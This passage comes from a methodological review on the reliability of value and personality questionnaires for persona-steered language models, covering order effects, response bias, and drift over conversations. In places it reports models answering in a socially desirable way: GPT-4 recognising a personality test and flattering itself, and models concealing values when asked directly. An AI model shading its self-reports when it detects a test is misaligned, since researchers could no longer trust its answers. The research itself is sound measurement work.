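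The second explanation concerns the labels. Didenko and colleagues review a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6 percent of 1,000 questions and D for 15.8 percent, although the correct answers were evenly distributed. Moving the letters to other positions made little difference, but removing them made the choices much more even. Kandlinger and colleagues likewise found that instruction-tuned models answered more consistently across shuffled orders when the options had no labels. But labels can't explain everything. When Jung and colleagues reversed a scale, 5 still meant "strongly agree" but came first, so a model with a fixed preference for the number 5 would have passed that test.

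An average over many questions can hide these effects. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports results for 1,402 ambiguous questions, each shown with its three options in three rotated orders. Using only one order would have misstated how often the model chose "unknown" by 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8 percent of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when only the order changed. Such errors can cancel out over 1,402 questions, but they are unlikely to do so over the two tradition portraits in the European Social Survey.

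A fixed order doesn't solve the problem. The options in the scenario test by Didenko and colleagues always appear in the same order, and the option that counts toward the score comes second in 129 of the 141 items they could classify. They point out that a model's preference for one position would add a constant to its score. Reruns would reproduce this constant, so it would look like part of the model's values.

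*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in more recent unsteered models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 82.7 percent of model-item pairs, the answer was the same in all 33 draws, 12 of which had the options flipped. Listing an option first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which leaned toward the last option by up to 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions and 12.9 points in forced choices, but toward the first option by up to 15.8 points when it restated its view in its own words. If steering targets built on such a model differ in the strength of this bias, errors on a forced-choice test and an open-ended test could be negatively correlated, and the two instruments would then agree even less than the ceiling allows.

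### When a rewording becomes a different question

A changed answer counts as error only if the question still means the same thing. One of Alhetelah and Ahmad's questions asks whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden", a phrase that could cover rent and food, and another asks whether students have a right to attend without paying fees. A person could sensibly answer yes to one and no to another. Only one of the two researchers checked the paraphrases, so some of the inconsistency they measured may come from models responding correctly to a different question.

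Rewording can also conceal a problem. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 unsteered models ten questions from international value surveys. The questions stayed fixed while the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes them, varied. It described the respondent in ten ways, such as "a typical person", and in three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. That makes 30 variants. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

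NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs of one prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' mean answers. A ratio above 1 means that a model's noise exceeds the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question (42 percent), and the median was 0.87.

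In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, sometimes refused to answer the survey's own question about how important God is in the respondent's life. The paraphrase was the noisiest of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. Restoring the original wording lowered the ratio to 0.95, but the refusals returned.

Refusals can also make a question look more reliable than it is. Under the original wording, AceGPT-7B gave a usable answer for only 4 of the 30 prompts. All four were identical, so its σ_prompt is zero, the same as for a perfectly stable model. Nguyen and Ahmad leave out combinations with fewer than two usable answers, such as Llama 3.1 8B's ratings of abortion, which it refused to give under any prompt. A researcher who steers models should also report how often each target refuses. If a model steered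 toward tradition answers questions about religion and one steered toward novelty declines them, dropping the refusals leaves out part of the steering's effect.

Some of the 30 prompts may not be interchangeable either. One describes the respondent as "a world citizen", which is hardly neutral before a question about national pride. The combative prompts ask for direct or decisive answers, which might push a model toward the ends of the scale. Under Li and Ni's rule, tone would then be a fixed condition, as it would in any claim about models "under a neutral prompt".

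Changing the available answers can alter a question even more. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favored some countries over others. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison. The two versions are different questions, since only one allows the model to treat all lives as equal, and an average of their scores would not describe the model's answers to either.

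A practical check is to give both wordings to people, as Jung and colleagues did. If people change their answers as often as the models do, the rewording has probably changed the question. Participants in that study answered both versions in one session and may have remembered their first answers, so waiting a few days between versions would make the check fairer.

### Steered models

Khan and colleagues tested both answer format and steering. For the format test, they gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five unsteered models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the direction of the four-point scale and asked for either the number of an answer or its text. Reversing the scale also reassigned the numbers, so 1 meant "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other. All five models changed their answers significantly. On a scale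 from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

For the steering test, Khan and colleagues prompted the same models to answer like people from one of 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. With a prompt that a program had optimized on human answers, the ratio was still 1.94. Khan and colleagues call this behavior erratic, but the ratio measures how far the models' answers are from people's, not whether they are reproducible. A model that gave the same unrepresentative answers every time would also score badly. Each country is also a single point, presumably an average over many respondents, and averages lie closer together than individuals do, so even a typical citizen might have a ratio above 1. The result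 is a reason to doubt that the prompts worked as intended, but it can't be used to estimate the reliability of steered models.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tests how answer order affects two ways of steering the small model Phi-3-mini. One is persona prompts, and the other is OpinionGPT, a set of fine-tuned versions of the model that represent different demographic groups. Reversing the order of the answers moved the mean response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the shifts did not differ systematically between the two methods. They therefore probably come from the base model rather than the steering.

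A shift that is the same for every steering target does not lower reliability if all targets receive the same answer order. If each target instead receives one of the two orders at random, its score lies 0.10 above or below its average over both orders, which adds an error variance of 0.01. When the targets' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the true variance is also 0.01, so answer order alone reduces the reliability to 0.50. The experiment avoided this error by reversing the scale for half of the sampled responses to each question.

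### Why a coefficient of variation is not a reliability

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report a figure that appears usable in the ceiling formula. They gave ten models the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) and 15,000 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas from Reddit, in which each of the four options expresses a different value. They also gave four of the models two tasks that named a value. In the first, the model had to pick the option that fits the value. In the second, the only task that steers the model, it had to answer as a person who holds the value.

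Huang and colleagues wrote a base prompt for each task and had five language models each produce a revised version. They then computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across versions divided by the mean. It was 9.3 percent for the PVQ-40, 2.5 percent for the dilemmas, 1.8 percent for picking an option and 1.7 percent for answering as a person who holds the value. The coefficient compares variation across versions with the mean score, not with the differences between models, so these figures don't show that the questionnaire is unreliable or that the other tasks are reliable.

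Suppose a value has a mean score of 4.3 on the six-point scale and a standard deviation of 0.4 across rewordings of the prompt. The coefficient of variation is 0.4 / 4.3, or 9.3 percent. If the true scores of the steering targets have a standard deviation of 1.2, the reliability is 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.16), or 0.90. If their standard deviation is 0.2, the reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16), or 0.20. Numbering the answers from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6 would raise the coefficient of variation to 12 percent but leave both reliabilities unchanged.

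The low figure for the dilemmas is just as ambiguous. Ten values share the choices, so each receives 10 percent on average, and 2.5 percent of that is a quarter of a percentage point. The models' value profiles on the dilemmas correlated at 0.99 or higher, so the models may differ by little more than that. If the true differences also had a standard deviation of a quarter of a percentage point, the reliability would be 0.50. The dilemma scores also average thousands of choices, compared with about four items per value on the PVQ-40.

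The five questionnaire prompts also differ in substance. One asks how well each statement fits the model's "personality", another asks about its reasoning patterns, and a third tells the model that the test measures Schwartz's ten values.

Huang and colleagues also gave the PVQ-40 in Chinese. Each model's Chinese profile correlated at 0.95 or higher with its English one. This is strong evidence of profile stability but little evidence of rank-order stability, because most pairs of different models already correlated above 0.85. The translation could have changed the models' order on any single value without lowering the profile correlations much.

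### Which published figures can enter the formula

| Study | Published figure | Can it serve as a reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Share of unchanged answers | No, but correlating the models' scores in both versions would give one |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Cohen's kappa | Roughly, but across questions within one model |
| Khan and colleagues | Shift in the mean answer | No, a uniform shift leaves the order of the models intact |
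| Huang and colleagues | Coefficient of variation | No, it ignores the spread between models |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | Standard deviations by model and question | Yes, across models, for one question at a time |

Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio is not a reliability, because it adds standard deviations where reliability adds variances. If every model had a ratio of exactly 1, the reliability would be 0.50 with all the noise from one source and 0.67 with equal noise from rewording and rerunning. But their standard deviations for each model and question are enough to calculate the reliability.

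One question asks how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 1 to 10. The models' mean answers have a standard deviation of 2.16, so their variance is 4.67. Squaring σ_prompt for each of the 11 models that answered and averaging the results gives an error variance of 1.48 for a single prompt. A thirtieth of this, 0.05, remains in the means and has to come off the 4.67. The reliability of one prompt is therefore

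*R* = 4.62 / (4.62 + 1.48) = 0.76

The same calculation for the abortion question gives 2.05 / (2.05 + 2.39), or 0.46. If a researcher asked each question once, under separately drawn prompts, the ceiling on the correlation between the two sets of answers would be √(0.76 × 0.46), or 0.59. Averaging over four prompts per question would raise the ceiling to 0.85.

These are rough estimates from very few models. AceGPT-7B alone accounts for more than half of the error variance on each question, and it gave 15 usable answers to one and 9 to the other. The friendly and combative tones also moved the models in a common direction on average. Giving all models the same prompt would remove that shift and make the reliability somewhat higher.

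The question about homosexuality also shows why counting changed answers can't replace this calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one under 25 of the 29 other prompts. But its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23, compared with 2.16 between models, so most of the changes were small relative to the differences between models.

If steering left the error variance at 1.48 and gave the true scores a standard deviation of 3, the reliability of one prompt would be 9 / 10.48, or 0.86. With a standard deviation of 1, it would be 1 / 2.48, or 0.40. To test whether steering changes the error variance, an experimenter has to reword the prompts for the steered models.

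## Response bias and how it imitates reliability

A model that tends to choose high numbers regardless of an item's content may get nearly the same scores after every rewording. The scores then look reliable, although they mostly reflect how the model uses the answer scale. Psychologists detect this response bias with reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait. If a respondent agrees with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", we learn very little about their neuroticism.

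Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 unsteered models, 46 with open weights and 10 proprietary. Their 29 instruments were the five trait scales of the IPIP-NEO-300 and 24 questionnaire scales and behavioral tasks about risk. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people on the personality inventory and 1,507 people on the risk battery. In a behavioral task, the equivalent of a reverse-keyed item is a problem with the options swapped. If the risky lottery is sometimes A and sometimes B, a preference for risk and a preference for the label B lead to different choices.

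### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ*ᵢ the respondent's trait level, *b*ᵢ their response bias and *ε*ᵢⱼ noise. The sign *k*ⱼ is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so the mean answer is *F* = *θ* + *b* on forward items and *R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b* on reverse items. Solving for the two unknowns gives

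*θ* = *m* + ½(*F* − *R*) and *b* = ½(*F* + *R*) − *m*

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model's trait level is 3 plus half the difference between its mean answers to forward and reverse items, and its response bias is half their sum minus 3. Suppose a model steered toward tradition has a mean of 4.6 on forward items and 2.8 on reverse items. Its trait level is 3 + ½(1.8) = 3.9 and its bias is ½(7.4) − 3 = 0.7. It would score 4.6 on a questionnaire with only forward items and 3.2 on one with only reverse items, after the usual recoding that subtracts each answer from 6. If a second model has means of 4.2 and 1.6, its trait level is 4.3 and its bias is −0.1. The second model is more traditional than the first but scores lower on the forward items alone.

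The same reasoning works for a whole group. A higher trait level raises *F* and lowers *R*, whereas a higher bias raises both. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance across respondents is therefore

Cov(*F*, *R*) = Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)

The correlation *r* between the two means is negative when respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positive when they differ more in bias. With the noise averaged out, each mean has variance Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*), and bias accounts for a share (1 + *r*) / 2 of it.

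### What the 56 models showed

For neuroticism, the correlation between forward and reverse means was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias made up 9 percent of the variance in people and 84 percent in models. Across all five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people, with bias shares of 9 to 16 percent, and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models, with bias shares of 81 to 90 percent. After excluding five models that gave the same answer to every item, the correlations in models were still +0.55 to +0.74.

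More capable models were only somewhat less biased. Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell slightly with size, but the trend was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models, tested in April and May 2026, matched the median person's bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness but had about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so the bias is not just a habit of agreeing. Other experiments support this. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) asked five models questions about legal texts. All five chose the second option more often when a neutral choice was reworded as an English yes-or-no question, which made that option "no". Four of the five still did so when the question asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant agreement. The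 German and Polish versions showed no clear pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds strong preferences for "yes" in some current models and for "no" in others.

Bias accounts for 84 percent of the variance in the models' answers to neuroticism items keyed in one direction, but not of the variance in their neuroticism scores. The IPIP-NEO-300 has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items for neuroticism, so after recoding most of the bias cancels and only a tenth of it, (33 − 27) / 60, remains in the score. Under the response model, bias then accounts for about 5 percent of the systematic variance. In instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, little or none of the bias cancels, so its share could be much closer to 84 percent.

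Models can still differ in more than bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate over 100,000 words five times each on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral a word is. They separated each model's bias, meaning its general lean on a scale, from its reactions to individual words. These reactions made up 16.9 percent of the variance on average, far more than chance would produce, and each model's reactions on one scale helped predict its reactions on the others. However, the morality scale had an unusually large bias, which is a bad sign for value questionnaires.

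### Why one-directional scales look reliable

If all the items of a scale point the same way, response bias makes the answers vary together and so raises Cronbach's alpha. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues found that the models' answers to different items correlated 0.61 on average, and alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would call excellent. On balanced instruments, with equal numbers of forward and reverse items, the average correlation was near zero and alpha turned negative, falling to −0.52 on one behavioral task.

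Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −0.95 with the average correlation between items in models, compared with −0.41 in people. When Meyer and colleagues varied the preceding context, how they read out the answers and the order of the options, the correlation in models stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Negation, which language models often handle badly, doesn't explain the pattern either, since leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changed the forward–reverse correlations for personality.

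Under the response model, alpha can mislead in both directions. Suppose a scale has ten items, each with a variance of 1, of which 0.1 comes from the trait, 0.5 from bias and 0.4 from noise. If all ten items point the same way, alpha is 0.94, but the trait accounts for only 16 percent of the variance in the score. If five are reversed, the bias cancels and the trait accounts for 71 percent of the variance, yet alpha is only 0.32. It is too low because bias moves forward items and recoded reverse items in opposite directions, which looks like inconsistency. A low or negative alpha on a short balanced scale therefore does not prove that its scores are worthless.

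### How bias distorts the agreement between instruments

The table continues this example with two ten-item instruments and gives the expected correlation between their scores. When the instruments measure the same trait, the true correlation is 1.

| Keying of the two instruments | Traits | Biases on the two instruments | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forward only | Same | Same | 0.94 |
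| Both forward only | Unrelated | Same | 0.78 |
| Both forward only | Same | Unrelated | 0.16 |
| Forward only and balanced | Same | Same | 0.33 |
| Forward only and reverse only | Same | Same | −0.63 |
| Both balanced | Same | Same | 0.71 |

Two instruments whose items are all keyed in the same direction can correlate 0.78 even if they measure unrelated traits, because the shared bias adds correlated error to their scores. Two instruments for the same trait can correlate negatively just because one has only forward items and the other only reverse items. How much bias two instruments share depends on how similar they are. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most stable within one inventory or one type of instrument, and less stable between questionnaires and behavioral tasks. Two questionnaires are therefore more likely to show inflated agreement than a questionnaire and a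 scenario test.

Correcting with alpha does not solve the problem. In the third row, dividing 0.16 by an alpha of 0.94 gives 0.17, so the researcher would conclude that the instruments measure different things. Dividing by the trait's actual share of the variance, 0.16, would give the true value of 1. For the two balanced instruments, the correction gives a value that is too high, since 0.71 divided by an alpha of 0.32 is 2.25 and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

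A stable bias would look reliable even in a correlation between two rewordings, because it comes back every time. To treat it as error, a researcher has to vary the direction of the items between replicates. That is difficult with the Schwartz portraits, which describe only people who hold a value. Centering the scores helps because it also removes any bias that affects every item equally. In a two-option scenario test, the simplest protection is to put the scored option first in half of the items. Similarly, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items in a questionnaire, but they have not tested this. Reversing it on every item did not help.

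### What changes when models are steered

Meyer and colleagues treated each model as a single respondent, at temperature zero and deliberately without persona prompts. They tested only personality and risk, so their percentages may not apply to values. Their bias share is a ratio, so it can be high either because the bias is large or because the models hardly differ in the trait.

Unsteered models seem to have very similar traits. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had mean agreeableness scores of 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 on a five-point scale. When traits vary this little between models,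 even a moderate response bias affects the differences in their scores more than the traits do.

Steering is meant to create trait variance. In the example above, the trait variance is 0.1 and the bias variance is 0.5, so the forward–reverse correlation is +0.67 if the noise averages out. If steering raised the trait variance to 1 and left the bias variance unchanged, the correlation would be −0.33. Steering several versions of one model would help further, because any bias they all share shifts every score equally and doesn't affect the correlation. But steering could also change the bias. A prompt to respect tradition might make a model more deferential in general, and so more likely to agree with whatever it reads.

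The test is to give a balanced instrument to all the steering targets and correlate their forward and reverse means. The correlation's sign is informative even if steering changes trait and bias together, because their covariance terms cancel, but the formula for the bias share assumes that trait and bias are independent. Comparing the half-sums across targets also shows directly whether some prompts increase agreement more than others.

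The closest thing to such a test is *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), which had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as real Lithuanian employees, using the employees' profiles as personas. The results are encouraging. In all 31 models checked, answers to forward and reverse items about organizational change correlated negatively, as they should if content matters more than bias. On an index equivalent to the half-sum, the models leaned toward agreement by only 0.24 human standard deviations more than the employees did. Individual models ranged from −0.54 to +1.26, so some still have the problem. The personas also described employees rather than value profiles.

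However, the models separated related subscales poorly. In the human data, 4 of 12 pairs of subscales were too closely related to count as distinct, while 35 of the 37 models had at least six such pairs. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think that the models reduce a persona to one general direction and apply it to every scale. Balanced keying can't detect this, because a model with a generally positive attitude will agree with the favorable items and reject the unfavorable ones.

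### Socially desirable answers

People and models often describe themselves as better than they are, which is a different problem from response bias. A model that overstates its agreeableness will endorse "Respect others" and reject "Cut others to pieces", which changes the half-difference but not the half-sum. Social desirability therefore shows up as trait variance, as Meyer and colleagues point out, and reverse-keyed items do not remove it.

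Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found social desirability bias in every model they tested, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. GPT-4 could recognize a personality test from five items. When it answered 20 items in one prompt rather than one at a time, its scores shifted 1.20 human standard deviations in the desirable direction. Reversing every item reduced the shift to 0.54 standard deviations. If a habit of agreeing were the only cause, reversing the items would have reversed the shift. Training may contribute, since Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had more desirable scores than their base versions.

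In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) steered nine models with 50 personas that had known Big Five profiles, and told them either to answer honestly or to make a really good impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress shifted scores significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead chose between equally desirable statements about different traits, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

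We cannot infer from these shifts how much the correlation between two instruments would fall. Okada and colleagues divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas, so the figure is largest when all personas move by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. The order changes only if some personas move more than others, which is likely when a persona is already close to the desirable end and has little room to move.

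Social desirability can make instruments agree too much or too little. If some steering targets produce more flattering answers than others on both instruments, the correlation rises. If only one instrument elicits such answers, the correlation falls. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes models that avoided endorsing hedonism, one of Schwartz's ten values, when asked directly but revealed it in indirect prompts. A portrait questionnaire and a scenario test could disagree about hedonism for this reason, even if the researcher averages over many wordings.

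Under honest instructions, scores from pairs of statements matched for desirability usually correlated less with the personas' intended profiles than the ratings did, although most correlations were still at least 0.50. Part of this difference may be due to test length, because the same 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

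## Value scores measured after simulated conversations

In ordinary use, a steered model seldom receives a question about values at the start of a chat. Earlier text, such as a joke it told or a grammar correction it made, is still part of its input when it answers. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested how much such unrelated conversations change the values that models express. The study correlated the scores of many steering targets across contexts, so its results suit the ceiling formula better than counts of changed answers do.

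### How one score comes about

Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models from six families, including Mixtral, Qwen, LLaMa-2 and GPT-3.5. They steered each model with a one-line prompt, such as "You are Gandalf from J. R. R. Tolkien's Middle-earth legendarium." One set of prompts named 60 Tolkien characters, and the other named 50 real people, including Marilyn Monroe and Nelson Mandela.

To score Gandalf on tradition after a joke, the researchers have one copy of the model play Gandalf and a second copy play a human user, whose first message is always "Tell me a joke." After the two copies exchange three messages, the researchers insert an item from the PVQ-40 portrait questionnaire as the user's next message, with the possible answers in random order. They record the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. They ask each item separately after the same conversation.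 The answers to the tradition items give the tradition score.

The other four conversations begin with a request to write a poem together, a sentence to check for grammar, a question about the Battle of Hastings, and a chess move. With five repetitions, this takes 50,000 or 60,000 answers per model.

To compute rank-order stability, Kovač and colleagues rank the characters on one value after each topic and correlate the rankings for every pair of topics. They average the correlations over the ten pairs, the ten values and the repetitions. To compute profile stability, they rank the ten values within one character, or within the unsteered model, and correlate those rankings across topics.

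### Why the two kinds of stability differ

Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had the highest rank-order stability, 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Qwen-72B reached 0.24 and 0.46, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 reached only 0.20 and 0.15 for the fictional characters. Kovač and colleagues cite human studies in which rank-order stability was higher, 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, even though those intervals were far longer than the models' short chats.

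Profile stability looked much better, with Mixtral reaching 0.84 without any persona. That test had no steering targets, so we can't tell from this figure whether differences between targets persist when the topic changes.

The two kinds of stability can diverge even for the same steered model. When Kovač and colleagues lengthened the conversations from 3 to 43 messages, Mixtral's rank-order stability for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, but its profile stability stayed high. The characters had drifted toward a similar value profile. If Gandalf and Sauron both end up rating benevolence well above power, each has a stable profile, but they differ little from each other. Using profile stability in the ceiling formula would therefore lead a researcher to expect far too much agreement between instruments. Another researcher who saw only the 0.16 might wrongly conclude that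 each character answered erratically.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one proposed cause of persona drift, which is that as a conversation grows, the steering prompt carries less weight relative to the text that follows it.

### From 0.43 to a ceiling

The correlation between the same targets' scores in two interchangeable contexts estimates the reliability of a score from one context. If two instruments both have a reliability of 0.43 and follow separate conversations, their ceiling is √(0.43 × 0.43), which is again 0.43. Two perfectly valid value tests would therefore look only moderately related. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging each instrument over five contexts raises the ceiling to

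5 × 0.43 / (1 + 4 × 0.43) = 0.79

After 43-message conversations, with a reliability of 0.16, five contexts would give only 0.49, and it would take about 20 to reach 0.79.

These figures depend on the assumptions that the second instrument is as reliable as the PVQ-40, that errors after different conversations are independent, and that the topics are interchangeable. The last assumption is doubtful. When Kovač and colleagues used 14 contexts instead of five, Mixtral's average stability fell to 0.33, and it was lowest between contexts with long opening messages. The 0.43 is an average over ten values, so the ceiling for tradition alone may be higher or lower. The 0.43 is also based on rankings, for which the formula is only approximate.

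The 0.43 also leaves out noise from changes in the steering prompt or the wording of the items, because both stayed fixed. Kovač and colleagues computed stability separately for each repetition, so the figure also leaves out the effect of answer order if that order stayed the same across topics within a repetition. The ceiling would probably be lower for a researcher who wants to generalize across steering prompts, item wordings and answer orders.

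### Giving both instruments after the same conversation

If both instruments are given after the same conversation, their errors can correlate, and the correlation between their scores can then exceed 0.43. The effect can be large when reliability is low. For example, two instruments with reliabilities of 0.43 that measure unrelated things have an expected correlation of zero after separate conversations. If they are given after the same conversation and their errors correlate at 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.5 × 0.57, or 0.29, and the usual correction for unreliability raises it to 0.66. If the instruments measure the same thing, the same error correlation raises their expected correlation from 0.43 to 0.43 + 0.29, or 0.72.

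In a real example, Kovač and colleagues also had the fictional characters decide how many of ten coins to give a beggar, and correlated the donations with the value scores. For Mixtral, the correlation with benevolence was just under 0.3, which they call low. But the donations had a rank-order stability of only 0.31, so the ceiling on the correlation was about √(0.43 × 0.31), or 0.37. The observed correlation may have been close to the highest one could expect. However, some of the agreement may come from the conversation topic, because they always paired scores from the same topic, such as benevolence and donations both measured after a grammar chat.

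When both instruments are given in one conversation, the first can also influence the second. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) compared sessions in which frontier models could see all their earlier answers with sessions that started afresh for each question. Recurring themes appeared about equally often on average, but they became more frequent from question to question when the history was available and less frequent when it wasn't. An instrument could therefore give different scores when it comes second than when it comes first. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeating the full instrument in independent sessions for this reason.

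In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a method that removes this influence while keeping the conversation. They copy a long conversation at a chosen point, ask a question in the copy, and then discard the copy. A researcher could give the questionnaire in one copy and the scenario test in another, so that the model answers each without seeing its answers to the other. The two sets of results would still share the errors caused by the conversation itself.

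Such copies can be used to estimate how much a shared conversation inflates agreement between the instruments. If both instruments follow conversations on the same five topics, a questionnaire score can be paired with a scenario score in 25 ways. Five pairings use the same conversation and 20 use different ones. The average correlation over the 20 can be compared with the ceiling. If the average over the five is higher than the average over the 20, the difference is an estimate of the inflation.

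Same-conversation testing is still the right choice for some claims. For example, a developer may want to know whether a questionnaire given halfway through a conversation predicts what the model does later in it. The conversation's effect on both scores is then part of what the developer wants to measure.

### When the questionnaire itself is the conversation

When a researcher asks all items in one conversation, the earlier items become part of the context for the later ones. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) measured how much item order matters in this setting in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, to 23 open models with 1 to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered the items in 250 random orders at temperature zero.

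Reordering the questions moved the personality scores by 20 percent of the scale on average. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.4 on the five-point scale.

Tosato and colleagues measured this mainly for single questions. The effect on a trait score depends on whether the errors cancel across items. Suppose a trait has nine items, each with an error standard deviation of 0.4, and the true scores of the steering targets have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the items' errors are independent, the error variance of the trait score is 0.16 / 9, and the reliability is 0.93. If the order shifts all nine answers by the same amount, the error variance stays at 0.16 and the reliability falls to 0.61.

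Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes the effect of question order, but it doesn't always make the answers more consistent. Tosato and colleagues asked models paraphrased questions with and without the conversation history. Seeing the history made answers vary more for the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, but less for the four larger ones.

Consistency also varied by persona. The models answered more consistently as a Buddhist monk than as the default assistant, and less consistently when the prompt described a person with schizophrenia. A single reliability figure for a set of steering targets can therefore hide large differences in noise between targets.

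### How newer models compare

The models in both experiments are old. Kovač's group later tested newer open models for the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, using a revised procedure with a new set of 50 personas and longer conversations, some based on Reddit posts. The most important change is that each persona usually gets its own topic, whereas all personas shared one in the original experiment, so a shift that a topic would cause in every persona now counts as noise.

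The table gives the rank-order stability of some of these models. Each stability figure is also the ceiling on agreement between two equally reliable instruments when each is given after one separate conversation. The last column gives the ceiling when each instrument's scores are averaged over five contexts.

| Model | Rank-order stability | Ceiling with five contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
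| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Mixtral, the best model in 2024, is now near the bottom of the leaderboard. The highest score is 0.81, about the same as the retest reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 that *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites for people who took a Big Five inventory twice, eight weeks apart. An unrelated chat therefore adds moderate noise for the best open models of 2025, and a few replicates are enough to control it.

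The Flowers Team also tests validity by checking whether a model's answers group into values as Schwartz's theory predicts. The best model reached 0.85 on one standard index of fit, where 0.90 is acceptable.

The leaderboard doesn't include any of today's leading models. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, though not on values. The researchers steered six models to act as five patients from published case reports. In each run, the model wrote about eating-related situations and then completed a questionnaire that scores eating disorder severity from 0 to 6.

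Over about 50 runs per patient, the coefficient of variation was 2 to 4 percent for five of the six models. As with the PVQ-40, a low coefficient does not imply high reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same coefficient, 3.2 and 3.3 percent, but Claude's mean scores for the five patients ranged from 4.08 to 5.40, while Llama's ranged from 5.33 to 5.52. Comparing the variance between patients with the variance between runs gives a reliability of about 0.92 for Claude, 0.86 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.81 for GPT 5.4 and 0.16 for Llama.

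Judging by rough figures from five patients, Llama hardly distinguishes one eating-disorder patient from another, even though it is among the most stable models on the leaderboard.

The more reliable models were not accurate either. Claude, GPT 5.4 and Gemini each produced a ranking of the patients that correlated only 0.60 with the published severities. Extending the conversation to nine exchanges raised the scores of four of the five models tested slightly, by 0.08 to 0.22 points, which moved them further from the published scores.

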